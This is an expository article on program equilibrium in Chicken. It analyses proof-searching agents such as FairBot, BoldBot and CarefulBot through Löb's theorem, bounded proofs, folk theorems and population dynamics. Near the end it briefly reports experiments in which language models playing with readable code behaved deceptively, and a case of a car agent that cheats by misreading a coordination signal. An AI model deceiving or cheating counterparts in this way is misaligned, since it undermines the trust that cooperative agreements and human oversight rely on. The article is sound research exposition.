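Critch and colleagues describe results like these as self-fulfilling prophecies and mention a story by the logician Raymond Smullyan about a cure that works only if the patient believes in it. Smullyan uses Löb's theorem to argue that the cure must work. CUPOD is more like an illness that strikes anyone who believes they will catch it.

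### BoldBot, CarefulBot and Gödel's sentence

Agents using the other two rules do the opposite of what they prove their opponent will do, so a proof about an exact copy's move would make its own conclusion false. If BoldBot proved that its copy goes straight, BoldBot would swerve, and so would the copy. PA would then have proved something false, which is impossible because PA is sound. BoldBot therefore finds no such proof, so it and its copy both go straight and crash.

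BoldBot swerves exactly when it finds a proof of ¬p. If such a proof exists, PA can verify it, so PA also proves that BoldBot finds it and swerves, which is p. PA would then prove both p and ¬p, so it would be inconsistent. Conversely, if PA were inconsistent, it would prove everything, including ¬p, and BoldBot would swerve. So "BoldBot swerves against its copy" is equivalent to "PA is inconsistent", which is false.

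For CarefulBot, p is equivalent to "PA does not prove p". Gödel constructed this sentence in 1931 to show that a system like PA cannot prove every truth about whole numbers. If PA proved p, p would be false. PA proves no falsehoods, so it doesn't prove p, and p is therefore true. CarefulBot swerves against its copy, and both get 0.

PA cannot prove ¬p either, since ¬p is false. Each CarefulBot therefore swerves without any proof of what the other will do. PA+1 does prove that both swerve, because they swerve at every stage from stage 1 on.

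The statement that BoldBot goes straight against its copy is also a Gödel sentence, because BoldBot goes straight exactly when PA does not prove that it does. Two kinds of self-referring sentence therefore account for all four matches. "FairBot swerves" and "CUPOD goes straight" are Henkin sentences, which state their own provability, while "CarefulBot swerves" and "BoldBot goes straight" are Gödel sentences, which state their own unprovability. All four are true, so in each match both players make the move that the sentence describes.

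### The error in *Modal Chicken*

According to Theorem 1.1 of *Modal Chicken*, the rule now called BoldBot swerves against itself. The post's proof is by contradiction. If BoldBot went straight against its copy, the copy would go straight too. But BoldBot swerves against opponents that go straight, so it would swerve, which is a contradiction.

The argument is mistaken because BoldBot swerves only against opponents that *provably* go straight, and a commenter on the post pointed out that a statement about BoldBot's move can be true without being provable. The commenter added that the theorem's conclusion must be wrong in any case. If BoldBot swerved against its copy, it would have found a proof that the copy goes straight, but the copy would also swerve, so the proved statement would be false.

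For some statements, we can go from "true" to "provable". If a search succeeds, PA can prove that it succeeds by checking the proof that the search found. BoldBot swerves only after a successful search, so if it swerved, PA could prove that it did. Theorem 1.1 needs the same step for the statement that BoldBot goes straight. The step isn't available there, because BoldBot goes straight when an unlimited search fails, and such a failure leaves no proof to check.

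Commenters also suggested the name BoldBot for the original rule and proposed the present CarefulBot as the correction. With the corrected rule, the theorem's conclusion is true and can be proved by contradiction. Suppose CarefulBot goes straight against its copy. Then it has found a proof in PA that the copy swerves. As long as PA is sound, everything it proves is true, so the copy does swerve. CarefulBot does the same as its copy, so it swerves too, which contradicts the assumption.

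### When the search has a limit

The results so far are for programs that search through every possible proof. Critch and colleagues ask what happens when a CUPOD that searches only proofs of at most k characters, where k = 10¹², plays against its copy. They consider three lines of reasoning, all suggesting cooperation.

For large k, two copies of CUPOD defect against each other, because there is a fairly short proof that they defect and both copies find it. The most common argument that they would cooperate is that such a proof would have to contain itself. To defect, CUPOD must prove that its copy defects, so it must prove that the copy proves that CUPOD defects, and so on without end. According to this argument, no finite proof could hold all of this, so both searches would fail and both copies would cooperate. Critch and colleagues call this the no-proof conjecture and show that it is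 false. They also prove a mirror-image theorem, that two copies of DUPOC, the bounded FairBot, cooperate for large k.

Critch and colleagues put the DUPOC question to about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty over several presentations, usually allowing about five minutes for small-group discussion. Around 95% wrongly thought the search would run out and the programs would defect. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* reports that none of the dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists asked gave a correct answer with a valid reason.

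Both theorems rest on a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length. Write □ₖp for "there is a proof of p with at most k characters". Let p[k] be a statement about the number k, and let f(k) be a computable limit that grows faster than the logarithm of k. The bounded theorem says:

> If the system proves, for all k above some point, that p[k] is true whenever p[k] has a proof of length at most f(k), then it proves p[k] for all k above some point.

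For CUPOD, p[k] is the statement that the program with limit k goes straight against its copy, and f(k) is k. If p[k] has a proof within the limit, CUPOD's rule makes p[k] true, so the theorem applies.

The logarithm comes from the length of the number k. A single proof of fixed length covers every large k, but to apply it to a particular k, we have to write that number down, which takes about log₂ k binary digits. For k = 10¹², that is 40 digits, while the limit on the proof is a trillion characters. As k grows, the limit soon becomes far greater than the length the proof needs.

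Critch and colleagues also assume that the system can check any proof with a second proof whose length is at most a fixed multiple of the first's. This keeps the argument within the limit when the system has to reason about its own proofs. The theorem doesn't establish how large k must be, and Critch and colleagues leave calculating proof lengths for particular matches as an open problem.

Searching through all strings in alphabetical order would take time exponential in the length of the proof, which is impractically long. But the theorem holds for any search order. If both programs try the right proof first, they finish in a fraction of a second. Critch and colleagues conjecture that a present-day home computer could run DUPOC against its copy using an existing proof assistant, a program that helps write and check formal proofs.

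The two-agent proof also has a bounded counterpart. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* calls a program G-fair if it cooperates whenever there is a proof that its opponent cooperates and that proof is no longer than the program's limit k plus an allowance G, which grows with the length of the opponent's code. If G grows fast enough, any two G-fair programs cooperate once both of their limits are large enough, even if their code and limits differ.

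Critch and colleagues extend the DUPOC result to programs that randomise. Their version cooperates with probability q if it proves that the opponent cooperates with probability at least q. For q of at least one half and a large enough k, two copies both cooperate with probability at least 2q − 1, or at least q² if their random choices are independent. In Chicken, independent copies with q = 9/10 can at best reproduce the mixed equilibrium, in which each averages −0.1. The ordinary FairBot does better without randomising, getting 0 against its copy.

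A search that is too short finds no proof, so each program makes its default move. This reverses the result for two of the four rules:

| Rule | Search too short to find any proof | Search long enough |
|---|---|---|
| FairBot | crash | both swerve |
| CUPOD | both swerve | crash |
| BoldBot | crash | crash |
| CarefulBot | both swerve | both swerve |

The first two entries in the last column are Critch and colleagues' theorems, with the moves renamed. The other results follow from the rules and hold for every k. If BoldBot or CarefulBot found a proof, however short, about its copy's move, it would make the opposite move. Its copy would do the same, so the proof would be wrong.

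CUPOD scores 10 points less when it has more computing power. Critch and colleagues see the same danger for human institutions. Two organisations may cooperate mainly because they don't understand each other, while each would defect if it became confident that the other would. If they then become transparent to each other, the expectation of defection can become self-fulfilling. Critch and colleagues advise moving from CUPOD-like policies to DUPOC-like ones before becoming transparent. In Chicken that would prevent the crash between copies, but a DUPOC-like organisation would still crash into anyone who never gives way.

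With a limit on the search, CarefulBot's swerve becomes provable, but only by a proof that CarefulBot cannot find. A limited search always ends, so tracing it step by step gives a proof in PA that CarefulBot swerves. Any such proof must be longer than k characters, since otherwise CarefulBot would have found it and gone straight.

### Why FairBot and CarefulBot succeed

FairBot and CarefulBot both get 0 against their copies, but FairBot's result depends on more conditions. FairBot is guaranteed never to swerve against a driver who goes straight. Two copies satisfy that guarantee whether they both swerve or both crash, so it doesn't determine the outcome. Proving that they swerve requires Löb's theorem, and a real program must also search long enough to find the proof.

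CarefulBot is guaranteed never to crash. Two copies of a deterministic program make the same move, and they crash if that move is to go straight, so any deterministic program with this guarantee must swerve against its copy. The argument assumes only that the proofs CarefulBot finds are correct, and it holds however long CarefulBot searches.

The two programs also treat the chance of a win differently. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* describes two FairBots running on computers in separate rooms and printing their moves at the same moment. Before either prints anything, each has a proof that the other will cooperate. It might seem that one of them could switch its move at the last moment without affecting the other, which in Chicken would turn a tie into a +1.

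According to the paper, no program can reach that outcome against FairBot. A program that would switch is not a FairBot, and its opponent would find no proof that it swerves. CarefulBot would switch, since it goes straight whenever it has a proof that its opponent swerves. Two CarefulBots can therefore both swerve only if neither has a proof that the other will.

Few simple rules have FairBot's guarantee and also tie against their own copy. A comment on the forum post *Is there only one FairBot?* considers rules that depend only on the opponent's move against them and don't nest □. FairBot is the only such rule with both properties. With nesting there are others, such as a rule that swerves if PA proves that PA proves that the opponent swerves.

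We can also count the rules of this simple kind that share CarefulBot's guarantee of never crashing. Any such rule has to swerve against NerveBot and against the disguised NerveBot, which swerves only if PA proves a contradiction. This fixes the rule's move except when PA is inconsistent, or when PA is consistent and proves that the opponent swerves. Two possible moves in each of these cases make four rules, all of which swerve against their own copies. Two of the four also go straight against SwerveBot. One is CarefulBot, and the other differs from it only in swerving if PA is inconsistent.

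Of the four rules that search for proofs, BoldBot and CarefulBot beat SwerveBot, while FairBot and CUPOD swerve against it. FairBot swerves because it proves that SwerveBot swerves, and CUPOD does so because it finds no proof that SwerveBot goes straight.

| Rule | Payoff against SwerveBot | Payoff against NerveBot | Payoff against its copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| FairBot | 0 | −10 | 0 |
| CUPOD | 0 | −10 | −10 |
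| BoldBot | +1 | −1 | −10 |
| CarefulBot | +1 | −1 | 0 |

Of the four programs, only CarefulBot swerves against NerveBot, swerves against its copy and goes straight against SwerveBot. No deterministic program can get a higher payoff in any of these three matches.

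## Two different rules, and which program to submit

FairBot and CUPOD copy the move they prove their opponent will make, while BoldBot and CarefulBot make the opposite move. When a copier meets an opposer, no pair of moves satisfies both rules, because two moves can't both match and differ. *A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2010) warns that conditional promises can conflict in this way. Two shops have a similar problem if each advertises that it will undercut any competitor's price by $50.

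The searching rules avoid this contradiction because they respond to proofs instead of moves. Every match therefore has an outcome, though often not the one we would expect from reading the two rules.

### Matches between different rules

CarefulBot swerves unless it proves that its opponent swerves, and FairBot swerves only if it proves the same thing. The stages of their match go like this:

| Stage | Has CarefulBot swerved at every earlier stage? | FairBot | Has FairBot swerved at every earlier stage? | CarefulBot |
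|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | yes (there are none) | swerves | yes (there are none) | straight |
| 1 | no | straight | yes | straight |
| 2 | no | straight | no | swerves |
| 3 | no | straight | no | swerves |

FairBot goes straight and gets +1, while CarefulBot swerves and gets −1. FairBot's rule is to swerve with those who swerve, but it goes straight because it finds no proof that CarefulBot swerves. CarefulBot swerves only because its own search for a proof fails, and PA can never prove that such a search fails.

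Critch and colleagues say that bounded FairBots reward "legible" cooperation, meaning cooperation that the other program can verify. They consider this an advantage because it gives programmers a reason to write code that others can understand. CarefulBot's code is short and clear, but the other program still can't verify its swerve.

FairBot does worse against BoldBot, which swerves only if it proves that its opponent goes straight:

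| Stage | Has BoldBot swerved at every earlier stage? | FairBot | Has FairBot gone straight at every earlier stage? | BoldBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | yes (there are none) | swerves | yes (there are none) | swerves |
| 1 | yes | swerves | no | straight |
| 2 | no | straight | no | straight |
| 3 | no | straight | no | straight |

BoldBot and FairBot crash. BoldBot gives way only to an opponent that provably goes straight. FairBot does go straight here, but only because its proof search fails. PA cannot prove that the search fails, so BoldBot goes straight too.

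The same obstacle explains most of the other matches. PA cannot prove that any of the four searching rules makes its default move, so a search for such a proof always fails.

- **FairBot against CUPOD.** FairBot looks for a proof that CUPOD swerves, and CUPOD looks for a proof that FairBot goes straight. Each is looking for the other's default move, so both searches fail. FairBot goes straight and CUPOD swerves.
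- **CUPOD against BoldBot.** CUPOD looks for a proof that BoldBot goes straight, which is BoldBot's default. CUPOD finds nothing and swerves. BoldBot then has no proof that CUPOD goes straight, since it doesn't, and so BoldBot goes straight.
- **CUPOD against CarefulBot.** CarefulBot looks for a proof that CUPOD swerves, which is CUPOD's default. CarefulBot finds nothing and swerves, which leaves CUPOD with nothing to find either. Both swerve.
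- **BoldBot against CarefulBot.** BoldBot swerves if it proves that CarefulBot goes straight, and CarefulBot goes straight if it proves that BoldBot swerves. Each is looking for the move that the other makes when its search succeeds. Löb's theorem applies as it does to two FairBots, so both proofs exist. BoldBot swerves and CarefulBot goes straight.

BoldBot against CarefulBot is the only match between two different searching rules in which either search succeeds. In the other five, both programs make their default moves.

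The result for FairBot and CUPOD holds for unlimited searches. Critch and colleagues conjecture that it also holds when both programs search proofs of up to k characters and k is large, but they list this as an open problem. The two programs are not exact mirror images, because the proof checker inside each one does not have the names of the two moves switched. We therefore can't use symmetry to conclude that they make opposite moves, and then use FairBot's guarantee to determine which one goes straight. A proof would have to show that one program's search ends without finding a proof and that the other program cannot prove this within its own limit. Unlimited searches avoid this difficulty because PA cannot prove that such a search fails.

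### The full table

Here are the row program's payoffs in every match between the six programs. Bold marks the best payoff any of the six gets against the column program.

| | NerveBot | SwerveBot | FairBot | CUPOD | BoldBot | CarefulBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **NerveBot** | −10 | **+1** | −10 | −10 | **+1** | **+1** |
| **SwerveBot** | **−1** | 0 | **0** | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| **FairBot** | −10 | 0 | **0** | **+1** | −10 | **+1** |
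| **CUPOD** | −10 | 0 | −1 | −10 | −1 | 0 |
| **BoldBot** | **−1** | **+1** | −10 | **+1** | −10 | −1 |
| **CarefulBot** | **−1** | **+1** | −1 | 0 | **+1** | 0 |

CUPOD is the easiest to rule out, because CarefulBot does at least as well as CUPOD against all six programs and better against four. The choice between FairBot and CarefulBot depends on the opponent. FairBot gets a higher payoff against FairBot, CUPOD and CarefulBot, while CarefulBot gets a higher payoff against NerveBot, SwerveBot and BoldBot.

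A pair of programs is in equilibrium if each is a best reply to the other. Four pairs pass this test:

- FairBot with FairBot, for 0 each.
- NerveBot with SwerveBot, BoldBot or CarefulBot. NerveBot gets +1 and the other program gets −1.

Two CarefulBots also get 0 each, but they are not in equilibrium, because either player could get +1 by switching to NerveBot or FairBot.

### Which ties are stable

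The table covers only six programs, but in a program equilibrium neither player can gain by switching to any program, not just these six. The pairs with NerveBot meet this condition, because NerveBot's player already gets +1, the best payoff in the game, and the other player can't get more than −1 against NerveBot.

**Two FairBots are in equilibrium, even if a player can switch to any other program.** To get more than 0, a player must go straight while the opponent swerves. FairBot never swerves against a driver who goes straight, so no program can get more than 0 against it, which is what each FairBot already gets.

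**A program that swerves against NerveBot cannot be part of an equilibrium in which both players swerve.** When both swerve, the other player gets 0, but could get +1 by submitting NerveBot instead.

The second argument works for any replacement that goes straight. Two deterministic programs that swerve against each other are therefore in equilibrium if and only if neither ever swerves against a driver who goes straight. If one did, the other player would gain by switching to that driver. If neither does, no switch can get either player more than 0. A stable tie between deterministic programs thus requires both to have FairBot's guarantee, which means that both crash against NerveBot. A program with CarefulBot's guarantee never to crash can't be part of a stable tie.

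FairBot's equilibrium has different advantages in the two games. *Modal combat for games other than the prisoner's dilemma* discusses strong Nash equilibria, in which no group of players could all do better by changing strategy together. The ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma has none, because both players would gain by switching together from mutual defection to cooperation. Modal agents can form one, for example when FairBot plays PrudentBot, and the post presents this as part of their appeal. In Chicken, the two players' payoffs never add up to more than 0. The ordinary equilibria, with +1 for one driver and −1 for the other, already reach that total, so FairBot adds an equilibrium with equal payoffs but doesn't increase the total.

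### What the folk theorems allow

In game theory, a "folk theorem" is a result showing that almost any reasonable outcome can be an equilibrium. The usual versions cover games that the same players repeat many times, so that each can punish the other later for misbehaving. Tennenholtz (2004) proved a folk theorem for programs that play only once, in *Program Equilibrium*.

His theorem uses a threat point, the lowest payoff that the other players can hold someone to when that person replies as well as possible. In Chicken it is −1 for each player, the payoff from the best reply to NerveBot. By the theorem, a pair of payoffs can arise in a program equilibrium exactly when the players could reach it by randomising independently and it gives each player at least the threat point.

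The proof uses a version of CliqueBot that plays its part of an agreed strategy if the opponent's text matches its own. Otherwise it plays a punishment, which in Chicken is to go straight. Anyone who submits a different program gets −1 at best, so neither player has a reason to switch if the agreement gives each at least −1.

If the players go straight with probabilities a and b, their average payoffs are a − b − 10ab and b − a − 10ab, which add up to −20ab and so never total more than 0. By choosing a and b, the players can get any pair of payoffs that are each at least −1 and add up to no more than 0. These include the tie at 0, both of the lopsided equilibria, and a split such as +1/2 and −1/2, in which one driver always swerves and the other goes straight half the time. They also include −1 each, which is worse for both players than the tie.

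Kalai and colleagues prove a broader theorem for two players, which also covers strategies that use a shared lottery. Their players choose commitment devices instead of programs. In the proof, each device contains a proposed lottery over outcomes, a number between 0 and 1, and a fall-back move. If the two proposals match, the devices add their numbers and use the fractional part of the sum to draw the outcome. A player who picks a number at random makes that fraction random whatever the other player picks, so neither can rig the draw. If the proposals differ, both devices play their fall-back moves.

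A shared lottery can raise both players' payoffs a lot. In one of the games that Kalai and colleagues discuss, the best equal payoffs under Tennenholtz's theorem are 3⅛ each, while a lottery gives 5 each. With the payoffs used here for Chicken, however, the two theorems allow the same average payoffs. A coin toss to decide who swerves gives each driver an average of 0, which they can also get by both swerving. The theorems would allow different averages if both swerving were worth −0.5 each, because a coin toss would still average 0, while the best equal payoff from independent randomising would be about −0.48.

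Kalai and colleagues also let players decline to commit. A player who declines just makes a move, and the opponent's device cannot take that move into account. BoldBot has no counterpart under that rule, so a NerveBot player who declined to commit would lose the benefit of readable code.

Both theorems establish which payoffs are possible, but not which ones the players will get. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that their equilibria require a high degree of coordination because there are so many. They compare the situation to a real estate office with a large stack of contracts, where a sale goes through only if buyer and seller sign the same one. The two probably won't choose the same contract without talking first, but informal, non-binding talk makes agreement fairly likely.

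FairBot needs less agreement in advance than CliqueBot, because the players don't have to settle on the same text. But CliqueBot's equilibrium is more stable in one respect, because a player who replaces one of two matching CliqueBots loses at least 1, while a player who replaces FairBot with SwerveBot loses nothing.

### A less costly refusal

So far, every stable tie has required programs that always crash with NerveBot. Programs that randomise can avoid this. *Modal combat for games other than the prisoner's dilemma* lets agents randomise and describes a general way to improve on a poor equilibrium. Each agent plays its part in a better set of moves if it can prove that the others will play theirs. Otherwise it plays its part in the poor equilibrium.

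In Chicken the poor equilibrium is the mixed one, in which each driver goes straight one time in ten and averages −0.1. Applying the method gives a softened FairBot, which swerves if PA proves that the opponent is certain to swerve and otherwise goes straight with probability 1/10. By Löb's theorem, PA proves that two copies playing each other will both swerve, so they tie at 0. If PA does not prove that an opponent is certain to swerve, that opponent averages −0.1 against the softened FairBot whether it swerves or goes straight. The tie is therefore stable, because neither player gains by submitting a different program.

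Against NerveBot, the softened FairBot swerves nine times in ten and crashes once, averaging −1.9, while ordinary FairBot gets −10. The softened program has neither of the two guarantees that FairBot and CarefulBot offer, because it sometimes yields to NerveBot and sometimes crashes with it. It can still support a tie because NerveBot wins +1 nine times in ten and loses 10 the other time, for an average loss of 0.1.

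In general, if a program swerves against NerveBot with probability q, NerveBot's player averages 11q − 10, which is at most 0 when q is at most 10/11. A program can therefore swerve most of the time without making it profitable for its opponent to go straight.

The smaller loss leaves less margin for error. A NerveBot player loses 10 against ordinary FairBot, but only 0.1 on average against the softened version. If some other players yield unconditionally, a loss of 0.1 may not deter anyone from submitting NerveBot.

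### NerveBots in a population of FairBots

In equilibrium, each player correctly expects the other's program. A player who has to submit a program without knowing the opponent needs to consider the population of programs it might face.

Suppose a share m of the population submits NerveBot and everyone else submits FairBot. A newcomer meets one of them at random:

| Newcomer | Against NerveBot | Against FairBot | Average |
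|---|---|---|---|
| FairBot | −10 | 0 | −10m |
| CarefulBot | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| SwerveBot | −1 | 0 | −m |
| NerveBot | −10 | −10 | −10 |

FairBot does better than CarefulBot only if m is below 1/10. If one program in twenty is a NerveBot, for example, FairBot averages −0.5 and CarefulBot −1. If one in five is a NerveBot, FairBot averages −2. CarefulBot does badly because it swerves against everyone, and FairBots go straight against it since they cannot prove that it swerves.

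SwerveBot beats both CarefulBot and FairBot whenever the population contains some NerveBots and some FairBots. It swerves like CarefulBot, but its swerve is easy to prove, so FairBots swerve in return. It also avoids FairBot's crashes. SwerveBot can do this safely only because other players' FairBots make NerveBot unprofitable, and it contributes nothing to that deterrent.

The arrangement weakens if too many players take advantage of it. In a population of FairBots and SwerveBots, everyone gets 0. A lone NerveBot gets +1 from each SwerveBot and −10 from each FairBot, so it averages more than 0 once SwerveBots make up more than 10/11 of the population. With softened FairBots, the threshold falls to 1/11.

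As long as any NerveBots are present, SwerveBots do better than FairBots and can gradually replace them. If FairBots disappear, the remaining two programs play ordinary Chicken. The population settles at one NerveBot in ten, and both programs average −0.1. A FairBot arriving then would average −1, so FairBots could not easily return. A CarefulBot would average +0.8, because it wins against SwerveBots and yields to NerveBots. But any NerveBot or FairBot that joined a population of CarefulBots would get +1, so that population would not last either.

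Critch and colleagues leave open the question of when a population containing bounded FairBots, playing the Prisoner's Dilemma, will evolve into one where every program rewards legible cooperation. They also suggest that a bounded PrudentBot, if one exists, could drive out programs that always cooperate, which would make it harder for programs that always defect to survive.

PrudentBot could play a similar role in Chicken, where it scores +1 against SwerveBot and ties with FairBot and with itself. Let s, p and m be the shares of SwerveBots, PrudentBots and NerveBots, with FairBots making up the rest. PrudentBot averages s − 10m and SwerveBot averages −m − p, so PrudentBot does better when s + p is greater than 9m. If NerveBots are rare, a modest number of PrudentBots is enough to keep SwerveBots from spreading.

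*Program Equilibria and Discounted Computation Time* (Fortnow, 2008) studies players whose payoffs shrink as their programs take longer to run. If searching for proofs reduces a player's payoff at all, the pair of FairBots is no longer an equilibrium, because either player would do better by switching to SwerveBot, which gets the same 0 against FairBot without searching.

A mixture of programs can fix this. Suppose each proof search lowers a program's payoff by a small amount c, and that FairBot runs one search and PrudentBot runs two. Let each player submit SwerveBot with probability c, PrudentBot with probability c and FairBot the rest of the time. SwerveBot averages −c because it loses 1 to each PrudentBot. FairBot breaks even in its matches, so its search leaves it with −c. PrudentBot gains an average of c from SwerveBots, which offsets its extra search, so it also averages −c. NerveBot,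 CUPOD, BoldBot and CarefulBot all do worse for small c, so the mixture is an equilibrium among these seven programs.

### Will everyone submit NerveBot?

Some pessimists on forums argue that players will not submit anything clever. If your opponent can read your code, you want a very simple program that always stands firm, because even a crude opponent can prove that it won't swerve. Everyone can see this, so they all submit such programs and crash. The pessimists add that programs able to do anything sophisticated with each other's code would usually be too complicated to analyse, so in practice they could use the code only in trivial ways, such as checking for an exact copy.

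The first part of this argument doesn't describe an equilibrium, because a player who expects to meet NerveBot gets −10 by submitting NerveBot and −1 by submitting SwerveBot. The argument does identify a real danger, however. Each player may expect the other to give way, and if both act on that expectation, they crash.

NerveBot's advantage over FairBot is also smaller than it first appears. Both get +1 against CarefulBot and −10 against NerveBot. FairBot gets 10 more than NerveBot when the opponent is FairBot and 11 more when it is CUPOD. NerveBot gets 1 more than FairBot when the opponent is SwerveBot and 11 more when it is BoldBot. NerveBot is therefore the better choice only if a player expects a good number of BoldBots or a very large number of SwerveBots.

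Simplicity helps a firm driver against BoldBot, which yields only if it can prove that its opponent won't. It makes no difference against CarefulBot, which yields unless it proves that its opponent will. The pessimistic argument therefore depends on whether other players have written programs that yield by default.

Even a player who accepts that only trivial checks will work can improve on NerveBot by submitting CliqueBot. CliqueBot goes straight against everything except an exact copy of itself, so it gets the same payoffs as NerveBot against all six programs in the table. Two CliqueBots with the same text swerve and get 0, which is a stable tie, whereas two NerveBots get −10, the worst outcome. The exception for copies adds almost no complexity.

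FairBot is the better choice if players can rely on proofs and expect others to do the same. CliqueBot needs less reasoning but more agreement beforehand. Neither helps much if players cannot form reliable expectations about one another, which is where the pessimistic argument is strongest.

People who study bargaining sometimes call this problem a commitment race. Each side hurries to bind itself first, and the two commitments can clash, as with Schelling's oaths sent by letter. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) notes that earlier work on program games focuses on Nash equilibria. The paper studies what happens when players fail to coordinate on one, and it allows them to hold inaccurate beliefs about each other's programs.

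This fits Chicken well. A player who thinks CarefulBot is the likely opponent can sensibly submit NerveBot, but if the opponent is FairBot, both players lose 10. The existence of a FairBot equilibrium doesn't prevent this loss, because an equilibrium assumes that each player correctly predicts the other's program.

The improvements in the paper's title are Oesterheld and Conitzer's idea. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) describes them as restrictions on commitments that are guaranteed not to harm any party. Moving from NerveBot to an agreed CliqueBot resembles such an improvement. If both players would otherwise have submitted NerveBot, they tie instead of crashing, and their results against the six programs in the table stay the same. The players still need to agree on CliqueBot's exact text, but not on who should give way.

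The folk theorems also assume that everyone knows the payoffs. A driver may not know how much the other minds losing face, and someone who would rather crash than swerve isn't playing Chicken. *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* adds devices that reveal private information when agreed conditions are met. It proves a folk theorem for this setting and gives sufficient conditions for an efficient outcome.

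Other recent work questions whether players can read and trust each other's programs. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) warns that revealing strategies or source code may be impractical and that players' commitments may be incompatible. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* cites experiments in which language models played games with readable code and behaved both cooperatively and deceptively.

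Even an accurate reading of the code may not be enough. *Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices* (2023) considers two cars that meet at an intersection, inspect each other's programs, check that they match, and follow a signal about who should stop. A car that has somehow learned to misread the signal does strictly better than one that reads it correctly, and an owner might also gain by modifying the car to misread it. The paper suggests that inspection might catch the misreading if it required a change to the program, but that there are other ways to cheat in how the game is run. It concludes that the players also seem to need some commitment to the form of the game.

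## The same rule with a stronger proof system

Two CarefulBots that search for proofs in the same system both swerve, and two BoldBots crash. Both results change if one player (the stronger) searches in PA+n and the other (the weaker) searches in PA+m, where n is greater than m.

### How the stages change

A search in PA+n succeeds at stage k if the target statement held at every stage from n to k − 1, regardless of what held before stage n. At stages 0 to n there is nothing to check, so the search succeeds automatically. In the notation of Barasz and colleagues, a PA+1 proof of p is □(¬□⊥ → p), meaning that PA proves "if PA is consistent, then p".

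Take two CarefulBots with n = 1 and m = 0. Each goes straight if it proves that the other swerves, and otherwise swerves.

- **Stage 0.** Both searches succeed automatically, so both go straight.
- **Stage 1.** The stronger player's search still succeeds automatically, so it goes straight. The weaker player has to count stage 0, where its opponent went straight. Its search fails and it swerves.
- **Stage 2.** The stronger player now checks stage 1, where the weaker one swerved. Its search succeeds and it goes straight. Stage 0 still defeats the weaker player's search, so it swerves again.

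Nothing changes after that. The same procedure settles the matches between two FairBots and between two BoldBots:

| Stage | Stronger FairBot | Weaker FairBot | Stronger CarefulBot | Weaker CarefulBot | Stronger BoldBot | Weaker BoldBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | swerves | swerves | straight | straight | swerves | swerves |
| 1 | swerves | swerves | straight | swerves | swerves | straight |
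| 2 | swerves | swerves | straight | swerves | swerves | straight |
| 3 | swerves | swerves | straight | swerves | swerves | straight |
| **Payoff** | 0 | 0 | +1 | −1 | −1 | +1 |

Other values of n and m give the same results. Two FairBots swerve at every stage, so it doesn't matter which stages a search ignores. With two CarefulBots or two BoldBots, the weaker player's search fails at stage m + 1 and at every later stage. By stage n + 1, when the stronger player first has something to check, the weaker player is already making its default move.

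Barasz and colleagues published a more general form of the FairBot result, in which two FairBots cooperate even if they use different proof systems, as long as both systems prove everything proved by some third system that can carry out the Löb argument. The two systems may contradict each other. For example, a FairBot that searches in PA+1 cooperates with one that searches in PA plus the false axiom that PA is inconsistent, although the second loses its guarantee because its system proves falsehoods.

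### What the stronger player learns

PA cannot prove that a player searching in PA makes its default move, but a stronger system sometimes can. CarefulBot swerves by default, so when a stronger CarefulBot plays a weaker one, it proves that its opponent will swerve and can safely go straight. The stronger of two BoldBots swerves, because it proves that the weaker one will go straight by default.

We can also pair different rules. Of the sixteen ways to match a stronger searching rule with a weaker one, only four turn out differently from the same match at equal strength:

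| Stronger player | Weaker player | Stronger player's payoff | Its payoff at equal strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| CarefulBot | CarefulBot | +1 | 0 |
| BoldBot | BoldBot | −1 | −10 |
| FairBot | CUPOD | 0 | +1 |
| CUPOD | FairBot | −10 | −1 |

In all four cases, the weaker player makes the same move as it did at equal strength, and the stronger player changes its reply. CarefulBot and BoldBot gain because they play the opposite of the move they prove their opponent will make, while FairBot and CUPOD lose because they copy that move. A stronger BoldBot does worse than its opponent, but it gets 9 points more than it would by crashing with an equally strong BoldBot.

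If both players had to submit CarefulBots and could choose only n, each would want the larger number. This game has no equilibrium, because a larger n beats any fixed choice, and a large enough n beats almost anything a randomising player might draw. *Modal combat for games other than the prisoner's dilemma* finds the same lack of equilibrium in matching pennies. With BoldBots, each player wants the smaller n, but they crash if they choose the same one. One player choosing 0 and the other choosing anything higher is an equilibrium, but as in Chicken, nothing determines which player gets the better outcome.

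A stronger proof system doesn't help CarefulBot against FairBot, which never swerves against a driver who goes straight. It can also hurt FairBot against opponents that test how it treats others. *Is there only one FairBot?* notes that FairBot over PA+1 is a different agent from FairBot over PA, though it also cooperates with itself and cannot be exploited. PrudentBot treats the two FairBots differently because it swerves only with drivers that PA+1 proves would go straight against NerveBot. FairBot over PA+1 still swerves against NerveBot at stage 1, so it fails this test and crashes with PrudentBot. Barasz and colleagues remark that running the test in a much stronger system lets PrudentBot cooperate with more agents without any loss of safety.

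### An argument from the comments

A commenter on *Modal Chicken* was the first to argue that the stronger of two CarefulBots wins. The commenter reasoned that the stronger player's system, PA+n, has an axiom that whatever the weaker player's system, PA+m, proves is true. If the stronger player goes straight, then PA+m cannot prove that the stronger player swerves, so the weaker player swerves. The commenter then noticed that exchanging the two moves turns CarefulBot's rule into BoldBot's, so the stronger BoldBot must swerve and the weaker one must go straight. The commenter ended by doubting whether the first proof is valid.

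The doubts are reasonable, because PA+n adds only the axiom that the weaker systems are consistent, and a consistent system can still prove false statements. For example, PA+1 cannot prove that if PA proves "PA is inconsistent" then PA is inconsistent, because PA+1 would then prove its own consistency.

The stage calculation above uses only the consistency axioms and gets the commenter's results. We can also repair the argument directly by reasoning inside PA+n:

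1. Suppose PA+n proves that the weaker CarefulBot swerves. The stronger one then goes straight, and PA can prove this by checking the proof that the stronger one found.
2. If PA+m also proved that the stronger one swerves, PA+m would be inconsistent. An axiom of PA+n says that it isn't.
3. So the weaker player's search fails, and it swerves.

PA+n therefore proves "if PA+n proves that the weaker player swerves, then the weaker player swerves". Löb's theorem also holds for PA+n, so PA+n proves that the weaker player swerves. The stronger player finds this proof and goes straight.

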